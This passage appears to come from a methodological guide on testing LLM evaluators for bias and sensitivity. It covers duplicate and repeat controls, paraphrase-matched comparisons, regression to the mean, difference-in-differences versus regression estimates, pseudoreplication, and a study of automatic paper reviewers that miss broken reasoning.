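| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
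| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% |

All four combinations passed the duplicate test, but both strict prompts missed the threshold for usefulness. Qwen3.6 missed it by half a point, a gap too small to show that it is useless. Under the strict prompt, Qwen2.5's ties rose from one to 67 in 204 real comparisons, while its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. This may suit a user for whom a wrong choice is worse than no choice. The increase in ties also shows why the duplicate test needs a positive control, because an evaluator that always returns a tie would get a perfect score.

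With zero preferences in 102 trials, the true rate could still be above zero. By the formula above, its upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/102), or 2.9%, which is below the 5% that the researchers allowed. They later ran the same questions through gpt-oss-120b, which preferred one duplicate over the other in two of 102 trials under the neutral prompt. That is only 2%, but the upper limit was 6.0%, so they could not certify that the true rate was below 5%.

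An earlier part of the study shows how pooling can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B compared 40 pairs of identical texts, 40 pairs of empty answers and 40 pairs that contained only blank spaces. It named a winner in 80 of the 120 cases (67%), all of them with empty or blank answers, and declared a tie on all 40 pairs with real text. Each of these two kinds of input was a single prompt sent 40 times, so the 80 failures amount to little more than two observations. They reveal a fault in handling missing answers, which a program could catch before they reach the evaluator.

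But an evaluator that shows no position preference on exact copies may still have one, because exact copies are easy to recognise. The same Llama model compared 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same position both times in 58 of the 60 pairs.

### Repeating the scores in a hospital audit

Young and Matthews's study of emergency patients included a control in which Gemini 3 Flash rated 500 descriptions twice at temperature zero. The level changed in 2 of the 499 valid pairs (0.4%). The flip rate after swapping gender and name was 11.7%, about thirty times as high, so noise of that size can't explain the flips.

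The control covered only one of the five models and ran on a different hosting service from the main test. Another condition in the study can serve as a second repeat test, although it was designed for a different purpose. In that condition, the researchers removed each patient's name, age and gender and replaced the pronouns with "they". The two descriptions in a pair should then have been identical, so any difference between their verdicts should be noise, unless some trace of gender remained.

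| Model | Gender and name swapped | Name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews allowed 5% for random variation and conclude that all five models respond to gender by more than that. The flip rates support this for Gemini and, less strongly, for GPT-4.1 Nano. The other three models changed their verdicts about as often, or more often, when there was no gender difference left to respond to. The noise may differ between full and shortened descriptions, but a limit of 5% was clearly too low for these models.

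For DeepSeek there is better evidence in the direction of the changes. When its verdicts on a pair differed, it rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. With the identifying details removed, the ratio was 1.00. Noise should fall on both versions equally, so the imbalance points to a real effect of gender. Its net size is

12.0% × (2.15 − 1) / (2.15 + 1) = 4.4%

of pairs, far less than the flip rate suggests.

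### The smallest change worth detecting

Before collecting any posttest scores, the researcher decides the smallest change that would matter, based on how people use the scores. If a course has grade bands ten points wide, an average shift of one point will rarely change a student's grade, but a contest decided by half a point needs a test that can detect much smaller shifts.

The pretest then shows how many calls it takes to detect such a change. Let *s* be the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same essay and *d* the smallest change that matters. For a single essay, an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly

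```
calls per version  =  16 × s² / d²

s = 4, d = 4:   16 calls
s = 4, d = 2:   64 calls
```

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many calls. Averaging over many essays reduces the number of calls needed for each essay, so published recommendations are lower. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and Ayyagari recommends at least five.

Comparing answers of similar quality takes more calls. For each of 29 questions, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models 50 times which of two good answers was better. On average, a majority vote needed 11 calls to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between calls, so part of the disagreement came from a preference for one position. Fewer calls might have been enough with a fixed or balanced order.

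Calling the evaluator more times on each item can't make up for having too few items. Ayyagari ranked ten models by their scores and counted how many of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate. On Arena-Hard, six or seven pairs were too close, depending on the evaluator. Removing all noise between runs still left five to seven, because the 500 questions are only a sample of those people might ask.

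### Essays that improve by themselves

Researchers often use the pretest to pick items, for example the lowest-scoring essays for an edit that adds evidence. These essays will tend to score higher the next time even if nobody edits them, because of regression to the mean.

Suppose that 90 essays fall into three groups of 30, with long-run average scores of 64, 70 and 76. On each call, noise changes the score by −6, 0 or +6 points with equal probability. A typical pretest would produce the following scores.

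| Long-run average | Scores 6 too low | Scores exact | Scores 6 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 essays at 58 | 10 at 64 | 10 at 70 |
| 70 | 10 essays at 64 | 10 at 70 | 10 at 76 |
| 76 | 10 essays at 70 | 10 at 76 | 10 at 82 |

The researcher selects the 30 essays that scored 64 or less. Their pretest average is (58 + 64 + 64) / 3 = 62. But twenty of them scored below their long-run averages and none scored above, so the group's long-run average is (64 + 64 + 70) / 3 = 66. If the evaluator scores the unchanged essays again, their average should rise by four points.

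Suppose the researcher adds evidence to these essays and they average 69. That is seven points above the pretest, but the edit produced only three of them. If the researcher had instead removed evidence, and the removal itself had lowered scores by four points, the average would have stayed at 62 and the evaluator would have seemed not to respond.

The size of the rise depends on how much of the spread in scores is noise. The expected new score is

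overall mean + reliability × (pretest score − overall mean),

where reliability here means the share of the variance in pretest scores that comes from lasting differences between essays. In the example, the variance is 24 between essays and 24 from noise, so reliability is 0.5 and the formula gives 70 + 0.5 × (62 − 70) = 66. At a reliability of 0.95, the rise would be only 0.4 points.

The remedy is to score the selected essays again before editing them and use only the new scores as the baseline. Because the first scores determined which essays were selected, their errors tend to go in the same direction. Errors in the new scores are as likely to be high as low. The essays with added evidence show the true effect, a gain of three points, when compared with the new baseline of 66.

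## Choosing comparison groups

An essay's score may fall from 80 to 62 after a researcher removes its evidence, even if the missing evidence did not cause the drop. The evaluator's scores may vary that much between calls, the provider may have updated the model, or the evaluator may react to any change in the text. A comparison group rules out some of these explanations, and which ones it rules out depends on what the group receives.

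| Comparison | In the essay example | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unchanged item, scored again | The original essay in a new call | Noise between calls | Reactions to any change in the text |
| An item left unedited while others are edited | Another essay, scored at both times without changes | An update to the evaluator, if it affects both essays alike | Reactions to any change in the text |
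| A neutral edit of matched size | The essay with as many words cut but its evidence intact | Reactions to editing as such | Side effects that only the main edit has |
| A reference instrument scoring the same edits | A program that counts figures and quotations | An edit that altered nothing the instrument can detect | Which of the two responses is right |
| Human raters scoring the same edits | Teachers who grade both versions | An edit that makes no difference to readers | Why the evaluator responded as it did |

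Unedited items and neutral edits show how the evaluator behaves when the feature of interest doesn't change. Researchers can also give items in which the feature has changed to reference instruments and human raters, to see how other judges respond.

### Items that nobody edits

Scoring the original again, or comparing it with an exact duplicate, measures the evaluator's noise. Shuffling the order of the calls guards against mistaking the effect of an evaluator update partway through for an effect of the change being tested.

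Repeating the original doesn't help when the things being judged are always new, as when a company uses an LLM to score its chatbot's answers every day. If the average score falls, either the chatbot has got worse or the evaluator has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the evaluator regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Changes to the chatbot can't affect these answers, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the evaluator. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the evaluator, the method attributed the shift correctly in all 60 runs. A small set can be enough, since rescoring 20 essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) revealed four of five shifts in LLM essay graders.

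The unedited items do have to resemble the edited ones. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 was stricter on the weakest third of the proposals by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on the strongest third by 0.43. Suppose a researcher had edited the weak proposals and left the strong ones alone, and this update had arrived between pretest and posttest. Subtracting one change from the other would give

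−0.80 − 0.43 = −1.23

standard deviations, a large apparent effect from an edit that did nothing.

### Every edit also changes the wording

An evaluator can judge unedited text consistently and still react to almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that studies which change one detail of a text to see how a model's output changes usually overlook this. Changing a patient from a man to a woman also changes the words in the description, how common they are and how they fit the surrounding sentences. The edit is therefore a compound treatment, which combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording.

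A researcher could also change the patient's gender in several ways, by swapping pronouns, stating the gender outright or giving the patient another name. If the model reacts differently to each, there is no single effect of gender to measure. Epidemiologists call the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect "treatment variation irrelevance". Yang and colleagues list three options for when it fails: define the edit more narrowly, show that the result is the same across many wordings, or estimate an average effect and check whether it exceeds the effect of harmless rewording. They use the third option in their paper.

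Its opening example uses 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosing a patient, chosen so that gender should not affect the answer. A model with 8 billion parameters, derived from DeepSeek-R1, changed its answer to 14.9% of them when the researchers swapped the patient's gender. It changed 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% does not by itself show gender bias. A related model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after paraphrasing. This difference was significant, but it was only 1.4 percentage points, about a fifth of the 7.4%.

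Yang and colleagues then reanalysed part of *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which had reported that LLMs were more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and style of writing. They used 100 of its medical cases and four of its edits, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound hesitant, or made the patient's language more colourful. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether the patient could manage at home. Yang and colleagues measured the resulting change in five ways and compared it with the change from a paraphrase of similar size, which made 120 tests. Only five were significant, all for colourful language and the smaller model, so none of the gender tests was significant.

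The reanalysis undermines the claim that these models respond more to gender than to ordinary rewording, but it doesn't show that the edits had no effect. Five of the 120 statistical tests were significant, and they come from only two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, so they are not five separate findings. The other 115 could have missed real effects because there were only 100 cases. On the unedited texts, the smaller model also answered "yes" 99 times when asked whether the patient needed tests, a referral or other resources, so some of the measures had almost no chance of detecting a change in its answers to that question.

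Repeating the original wouldn't have revealed the problem. The researchers also compared each edit with sampling noise, by running every prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7. By that standard, 14 of the 24 combinations showed an effect. Twelve of the 14 did not survive the comparison with paraphrases. (The two tests used different statistics, and the paraphrase test was more demanding in structure, so some of the 12 may have dropped out for that reason. Yang and colleagues don't try to work out how many.)

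### Matching the size of the edit

A paraphrase is a fair comparison only if it changes about as much text as the edit under study. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens (words and word fragments) changed by paraphrasing from 5% to 60%, the smaller Llama model's flip rate on the question about managing at home rose from 6% to 14%. A light paraphrase would therefore make a heavy edit look influential, and a heavy paraphrase could hide the effect of a light edit.

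To match each paraphrase to an edit in size, the researchers counted the tokens that the edit inserted, deleted or replaced and divided by the length of the original. A model then had up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that share. If every attempt missed, they generally kept the closest one that did not exceed the share. In one case, swapping the gender changed one token of 58, so the matching paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of an intense ache.

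They also tried a cruder comparison, in which every case began with the same irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. The table gives the extra flips, in percentage points, that each style edit caused on the question about managing at home.

| Edit | Model | More than the added sentence | More than the matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant language | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0 |
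| Hesitant language | Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 0 |
| Colourful language | Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 17 |
| Colourful language | Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 2 |

A researcher who had used only the added sentence as a comparison would have concluded that both models react to a hesitant patient. But making the patient hesitant typically changed more than half as many tokens as the original contained, far more than adding the sentence did.

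Close matching was much easier for small edits. When the target was to change at most 20% of tokens, 200 of 204 paraphrases came within the tolerance. Above 20%, only 43 of 196 did, and all the others changed too few tokens. Matching the colourful edit of the ache case required 222 token changes to a 58-token text, because the edit added so many words, and the best paraphrase had only 142. The number of extra flips for colourful language may therefore be slightly too high.

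Edits of the same size can still differ in other ways. Where possible, the same model should write both kinds of edit, since each model has its own style, and both kinds should pass the same checks, as in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*.

### Whether the comparison can find a real effect

If a comparison shows most findings to be indistinguishable from noise, it might be unable to detect any effect. Yang and colleagues checked for this with a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male, so nearly every answer should have changed. The smaller Llama model changed 87% of its answers and the larger one 96%, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than after paraphrasing.

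The negative control kept the question about gender but made the patient one year older, which should have no effect. No measure showed an effect for the larger model. For the smaller model, one of five measures was just significant (p = 0.046).

The positive control is an easy test, since few real effects are that large. Occupation classification provided a better test. Two Qwen3 models read 4,472 biographies and classified each as a professor's or a nurse's. Changing the subject's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 for both models. Log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability, so a fall of 0.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 38%.

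The log-odds varied widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so few biographies were balanced closely enough for a shift of 0.5 to change the answer. The gender swap changed the answer only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The effect stood out because it had a consistent direction, whereas there is no reason to expect paraphrasing to favour either profession. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the extra answer changes for the smaller model were no longer significant, but the shift in log-odds still was.

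Direction also matters in one of the paper's negative results. In 70 decision scenarios, changing the person described from white to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of answering "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 changes of gender, race or age passed the comparison with paraphrases, but those tests measured only the size of the changes in the answers, not their direction. If paraphrases moved the answers just as far but up in some scenarios and down in others, their average shift would be near zero, and a shift of 1.00 would still be evidence of an effect of race. These results are a weaker reason to doubt bias than the gender tests on medical cases, where the differences from paraphrasing were small and went both ways.

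### From answering questions to grading work

The models in these experiments answered questions about patients and other people rather than grading work. The reasoning still applies to evaluators because it concerns how an edit changes a text, regardless of what the model does with that text. For example, removing traffic counts from an essay changes its vocabulary, length and rhythm as well as its evidence, and an evaluator reads all of these together. The percentages don't apply to evaluators, since they also depend on the scoring scale.

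Zhang and Yang found the same problem in grading. They tested whether old and new versions of a model scored research proposals differently because the versions knew different things. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same packet of relevant facts about each proposal and, for comparison, packets of irrelevant facts in the same format. The irrelevant packets brought the two versions' scores 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations closer together, slightly more than the relevant ones did. As far as the study could tell, any effect of the relevant packets therefore came from their format. Zhang and Yang write that without such placebos they would have overclaimed three of their effects.

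A placebo is the natural comparison when a researcher adds something beside the item instead of editing it. For instance, to test whether an evaluator favours answers labelled as an expert's work, the researcher also needs a condition with an irrelevant label. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) showed five small models pairs of answers from the same source, with and without irrelevant labels. For four of the models, verdicts shifted toward one side by 0.18 to 0.49, where zero would mean the labels had no effect.

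### If the paraphrase changes the meaning

A paraphrase may change the meaning of a case. If it makes a symptom sound more serious, the model is right to answer differently, so the flip rate after paraphrasing will include some correct responses. This raises the rate that the edit under study has to exceed and makes the test too strict.

Yang and colleagues accept this. They write that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning, and that their tests become conservative when the meaning changes. A negative result, they say, therefore means only that the edit could not be distinguished from the paraphrases, and the edit may still have an effect. They also note that the positive control shows the tests can detect strong effects, and that some paraphrases fell short of their target size, which made an effect easier to detect.

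The objection is weak where the paraphrase replaces "somewhat" with "fairly", as with the gender swaps. It is more serious for the style edits, whose paraphrases rewrote much of the text. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) reviewed 24 rewrites by Gemma 4 31B, which was told to keep every fact and qualification. Twenty showed a possible change of meaning beyond the one Kaliutau had deliberately introduced.

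Having another model approve the paraphrases doesn't solve this. Kaliutau planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four models whether the meaning was the same. The change appeared either in an otherwise untouched passage or in one where Gemma had reworded everything else. A third condition added a short checklist to the instructions, covering points such as facts, qualifications, frequency and scope. The table gives the share of changed passages that each model wrongly approved.

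| Model | Change alone | Surroundings reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The models often failed to detect a change of meaning when the rest of the text had also changed, as it normally has in a paraphrase. In one case, DeepSeek flagged the change from "often" to "always" but called it minor and approved the passage. The checklist helped a great deal, but it might also lead models to reject sound paraphrases. Kaliutau tested only one harmless edit, a changed heading, so the study can't show how often that would happen.

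Having people check the edits is safer. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals to see whether edits to length and emotional tone had made the answers worse. A researcher can also write several paraphrases of each item and drop those that people say changed its meaning. If the flip rate hardly falls once these are dropped, changes of meaning were not the main cause of the flips.

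### Neutral edits that push verdicts one way

Some harmless edits move verdicts mainly in one direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied LLMs that judge whether a text is biased. The researchers took 3,822 short texts by Llama 3.1 8B, each responding to a question that invited a stereotype about one of two named people, such as who lacked stamina. The evaluator decided whether the text leaned toward one person, the other, or neither. The researchers then added surface noise, such as typing errors or informal spelling, and asked again.

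With a typing error attempted in 30% of words, the verdicts changed as follows.

| Evaluator | From neutral to biased | From biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama judged about 2,110 of the clean texts neutral and 1,710 biased. Typing errors changed 11% of the neutral verdicts and 0.1% of the biased ones, so the larger number of neutral verdicts doesn't explain the imbalance. For GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four models, changes in the two directions were statistically indistinguishable.

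The study counted a verdict as "biased" whenever the evaluator picked one of the two people, without checking whether the stereotype would suggest that person. Ryu and colleagues think that a neutral verdict requires understanding the whole text, whereas a fragment that survives the noise can be enough to pick a side. Llama may also default to the second person. It chose the second person about twice as often as the first on clean texts, and when the researchers combined three kinds of noise, 258 of its 288 new biased verdicts named the second person.

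Nobody checked whether readers would still understand the noisy texts the same way. At the heaviest setting, "do know" became "do now" in one example, and the names were barely recognisable. But the imbalance also appeared when the researchers removed only punctuation and capital letters, which can hardly have hidden the meaning.

Averaging over more calls won't remove a shift in verdicts caused by an incidental change to the text. Suppose a researcher inserts a stereotyped remark into neutral texts, in the careless spelling of social media, and Llama's verdict changes to "biased" for 30% of them. The spelling might account for 11 of those 30 percentage points. The researcher needs to compare these texts with ones that have the same careless spelling but no stereotype, and to count changes in each direction separately.

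The study also shows the limits of matching on the share of tokens altered. The next table compares three kinds of noise that altered about the same share, with verdicts summed across the four evaluators.

| Noise | Tokens altered | From neutral to biased | From biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation and capitals removed | 26% | 254 | 82 |
| Typing errors | 27% | 413 | 55 |
| Informal spelling | 25% | 433 | 53 |

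Typing errors produced 1.6 times as many new verdicts of bias as missing punctuation did. A neutral edit should therefore match the main edit in type as well as size. If the main edit deletes evidence, for example, the neutral edit should delete text elsewhere, and if the main edit swaps a word, the neutral edit should swap a different one.

### A reference instrument also receives the edit

A control group shows what happens without the treatment. In the Java study, SonarQube and Scalabrino's classifier received the treatment, because they analyzed the same edited files as the LLMs. They are therefore not a control group, even though they are in the second row of the table and their changes can be subtracted from the evaluator's.

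Suppose the essay's score falls by 18 points when its evidence is removed. The invented figures below show how the interpretation of that fall would depend on the comparison used.

| Comparison | Evaluator's change | Comparison's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay, scored again | −18 | 0 | −18 |
| Program that detects the missing evidence | −18 | −18 | 0 |
| Program that ignores evidence | −18 | 0 | −18 |

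With the rescored original as the comparison, a difference of zero would mean that the evaluator had not responded to the edit. Zero means something else with the program that detects missing evidence, namely that the evaluator and the program responded equally. The program that ignores evidence gives the same −18 as the rescored original, because the edit doesn't affect its score, but this comparison can't rule out an update to the evaluator as the cause of the fall. An update would have lowered the original's second score too, and the difference would have shrunk to zero. The program runs on other software, so its score would not have changed, and the update would still look like an effect of the edit.

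When the evaluator and a reference instrument respond differently, either may be right, or both may be wrong. Agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right, because both may be reacting to the essay's shorter length.

Health researchers face the same difficulty when they test whether a questionnaire detects changes in patients. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) describes standards that a panel of 43 experts agreed on. It calls this ability responsiveness and treats it as the validity of a change in score, not of a single score. The panel concluded that no gold standard exists for questionnaires about patients' own health, except when a shortened questionnaire can be compared with its full version. It found that researchers often wrongly treat the well-known questionnaire they use for comparison as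 a gold standard.

It advised predicting, before seeing the data, how changes on the new instrument should relate to changes on others. Researchers studying people with irreversible vision loss predicted that changes on two questionnaires about vision and quality of life would follow changes on another vision questionnaire more closely than they would follow changes in measured eyesight or general health. Someone testing an essay evaluator could predict that its scores will fall when a count of cited evidence falls, and that they will follow a measure of spelling much less closely. A failed prediction wouldn't show which instrument was at fault, but several successful predictions would make it more plausible that the evaluator measures support for claims.

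### Human raters on the same edits

Human raters also receive the edit, so they are not an untreated control. Their ratings are often closer than a program's output to what the score is meant to measure, especially if it is meant to predict what readers will think. But irrelevant changes can sway people too. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, 2024) found that both human and LLM judges were vulnerable to edits to the answers.

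Human evaluators can remember a case they have already judged. In the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, 36 medical students answered the same questions about the edited cases as the LLMs did, and no student saw two versions of one case. This kept them from noticing what had changed, but it meant that any comparison between versions also compared different students. The students' agreement was modest (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), so a changed answer may reflect a different student rather than the edit.

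The LLMs were more sensitive than the students to edits to gender and style, while the students' decisions shifted more when an LLM had turned a case into a conversation or a summary. A summary may omit or play down clinical details, and a reader who then decides differently may be responding correctly to what is left. The students' larger shift therefore doesn't show that the LLMs handled summaries better.

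The students never read neutral paraphrases of the cases, so the LLMs' greater sensitivity to gender could reflect a greater sensitivity to any rewording. The reanalysis by Yang and colleagues suggests that it may, at least for the Llama models. To find out, a researcher would have to show both people and models two edited versions of each case, one that changes the patient's gender and one that changes the same number of words but keeps the gender the same.

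That adds to a considerable cost. Each case took a student about five minutes, at $60 an hour, so reading each of the study's 800 texts three times would cost about $12,000. A study with less money can ask people about a random sample of the edits, as long as the sample includes neutral ones.

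## Estimating the response and testing it

Once a researcher has scores for the originals, the edited items and the comparison versions, they estimate how strongly the evaluator responded and calculate how far chance could have moved that estimate.

### Three estimates from the same scores

Suppose two teachers each supply four essays. A researcher removes the evidence from the first teacher's essays and cuts the same number of words, but no evidence, from the second teacher's. The scores below are invented.

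| Batch | Pretest | Posttest | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence removed | 60, 70, 80, 90 (mean 75) | 46, 52, 60, 70 (mean 57) | −18 |
| Other words cut | 50, 60, 70, 80 (mean 65) | 40, 46, 54, 64 (mean 51) | −14 |

The change score in the first batch is −18. It equals the effect of losing the evidence only if nothing else would have changed the scores.

Subtracting the second batch's change gives −18 − (−14) = −4, which economists call the difference-in-differences estimate. This estimate relies on the assumption that without the loss of evidence, both batches would have changed by the same number of points on average.

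Regression on the pretest, also called analysis of covariance, compares essays that started with the same score. It fits the equation

```
posttest = a + b × pretest + d × (1 if evidence removed, 0 if not) + error
```

and takes *d* as the effect. In these data *b* is 0.8, so

```
d = (57 − 51) − 0.8 × (75 − 65) = −2
```

This assumes that two essays with the same pretest score would have had the same expected posttest score, whichever batch they came from, if both had kept their evidence.

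Difference-in-differences is the same calculation with *b* set to 1. The two estimates agree when the batches start at the same level or when *b* is actually 1. Otherwise they can contradict each other. *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome* describes this problem, known as Lord's paradox.

Which estimate is right depends on why *b* is below 1. Noise in the pretest may have flattened the slope through regression to the mean. If so, the batches really do differ by ten points, but the regression adjusts for only eight of them, and −4 is the better estimate. Alternatively, any cut may lower a strong essay's score more than a weak one's. In the second batch, essays lost two more points for every ten extra points on the pretest. The stronger first batch would then have lost 16 points even with its evidence intact, which leaves −2 as the effect of removing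 the evidence.

These explanations are hard to separate with students, but a researcher can average many calls to an LLM evaluator for each essay until the pretest contains almost no noise. If the slope is still 0.8, strong essays do lose more.

Methodologists disagree about how far to trust changes in scores when the groups were not randomised. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* argues for the claim in its title. Randomly assigning the edits mostly resolves this disagreement. *Does Exercise Improve Cognitive Performance?* reports a consensus that regression is then better than analysing change scores, because it can detect smaller effects.

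Giving every essay both edits avoids the problem altogether. The original's score is then the same on both sides of the subtraction and cancels:

```
(evidence removed − original) − (words cut − original) = evidence removed − words cut
```

The pretest still shows how large each response is, but it no longer affects the estimate.

### What counts as one observation

Suppose a researcher makes two versions of each of six essays, one with the evidence cut and one with other words cut. The evaluator scores each version ten times and gives it the same score every time. Scores for the first version minus scores for the second are −9, −8, −7, −1, 0 and +1 points, a mean of −4. The uncertainty around that mean depends on whether the researcher treats the six essays or the 60 pairs of scores as independent observations.

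```
60 runs, treated as independent:   standard error 0.53,  95% interval −5.1 to −2.9
 6 essays:                         standard error 1.83,  95% interval −8.7 to  0.7
```

Each essay produced the same number in all ten runs, so the repeated runs add no new information, and counting them separately makes the effect look more certain than it is. The calculation with 60 runs tests whether the evaluator would score these six essays the same way tomorrow, not whether it would respond to the evidence in a seventh. It showed almost no response in half of the six.

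Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million packets in one run, where the researcher has only one experimental unit, observed a million times. The remedy is to average the runs for each item first and then calculate the standard error from the item averages, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for tests of language models.

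More runs do help when scores vary, but only up to a point. Let *n* be the number of essays and *K* the number of calls per version. Let σ be the standard deviation of repeated scores for one version, and ω the standard deviation of the true response from essay to essay. Then

```
standard error = √( (ω² + 2σ²/K) / n )

with ω = 4 and σ = 4:
 6 essays,   1 call  per version:   2.83
 6 essays,  10 calls per version:   1.79
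 6 essays, 100 calls per version:   1.65
60 essays,   1 call  per version:   0.89
```

Extra calls per essay shrink only the part of the uncertainty that comes from σ, the variation between repeated calls on the same essay. Sixty calls per condition give half the standard error when the researcher spreads them over sixty essays instead of six.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise. When comparing two models on the same questions, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger, so averaging several answers per question made the comparisons much more sensitive. Averaging helps less when an evaluator's runs are nearly identical. Wang also notes that only prediction noise matters if the test items are the only ones of interest. This applies to a teacher who wants to know how an evaluator treats this year's thirty essays.

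Items can also be too closely related to count separately. When Miller adjusted for this on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. The same concern applies to the Java classes that shared a program, but the adjustment needs many groups to work. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

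### Do automatic reviewers notice broken reasoning?

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested systems that write peer reviews. They used 133 accepted papers from AI and language-technology conferences and assumed that accepted papers are mostly sound. GPT-4o-mini mapped each paper's research logic, the chain from method to results to conclusions to main finding, then broke one link and edited the paper's text to match.

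This produced 391 broken versions, up to three per paper. Some restated a correlation as a cause, reversed a cause and its effect, or dropped the conditions on a finding. In others, the conclusion included a result that no experiment had produced, or a result was now too weak to support the conclusion. Another model, Phi-4, made 540 neutral versions by switching sentences between active and passive voice, swapping American and British spelling, adding small language errors, or rearranging the layout.

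Three postgraduate researchers checked 92 of the broken versions with the edits highlighted. They judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% changed no more than necessary. But their agreement on soundness was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the two researchers behind the study read ten neutral versions of each type and found the meaning intact in all of them. If a tenth of the broken versions were actually sound, the average response would shrink by about a tenth, which is too little to hide a strong response.

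Twelve reviewing systems then reviewed the originals and the edited versions. Nine were general models with a reviewing prompt, two were models trained on peer reviews, and one had several LLM agents discuss the paper. Dycke and Gurevych compared each review of an edited paper with the review of its original on three features:

- the number of comments on matters of research logic, which should rise when the logic is broken;
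- the share of positive statements, which should fall;
- the overall score, which should also fall.

### A model with a term for each paper

Each paper contributes about seven edited versions, and all seven changes subtract the same review of the original. If that review happened to be unusually harsh, all seven edited versions will seem to have improved the paper. Dycke and Gurevych therefore fitted a mixed model to each feature of each system's reviews. For version *e* of paper *p*, it has the form

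```
change_pe = β0 + β1 × broken_pe + u_p + ε_pe
```

where "broken" is 1 for a broken version and 0 for a neutral one. β0 is the average change after a neutral edit, and β1 is the extra change after broken logic, so β1 is a difference-in-differences. The term u_p, a random effect, holds whatever the changes for one paper have in common, like the item's own term in the additive model of a blocked design, and ε_pe is the remaining error. Nearly every paper has both kinds of edit, so a harsh first review raises both sides of the comparison and largely drops out of β1.

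The model uses the same β1 for every paper. If a reviewer responds to broken logic in some papers but not others, the standard error of β1 is too small, and letting β1 vary by paper would be safer. A standard error that is too small makes false positives more likely, so it can't explain a failure to find an effect.

No system responded significantly more to broken logic than to neutral edits on any of the three features. To compare the systems, Dycke and Gurevych calculated a standardised gap for each feature and averaged the three:

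```
z = |mean change, broken − mean change, neutral| / standard deviation of changes, neutral
```

The oracle is an artificial reviewer built to always respond to broken logic. It paraphrases GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper and, if the logic is broken, adds a comment on the flaw and lowers the score. The oracle's z was 1.702, compared with 0.126 for Reviewer2, the best real system, and 0.018 to 0.078 for the other eleven.

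### How much the null result rules out

The formula for z takes the absolute value of the gap, so even a reviewer that never responds will score above zero. With 391 broken and 540 neutral versions, the gap between the two means has a standard error of roughly

```
√(1/391 + 1/540) = 0.066 standard deviations
```

and the average absolute gap from chance alone is 0.8 times that, or 0.053. The median z of the twelve real systems is 0.052. This is a rough calculation, since it treats the versions as independent, but it suggests that the ranking is mostly noise. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that reviewing guidelines may distract some models, because prompts without them tended to rank higher. With gaps this small, the order needs no explanation.

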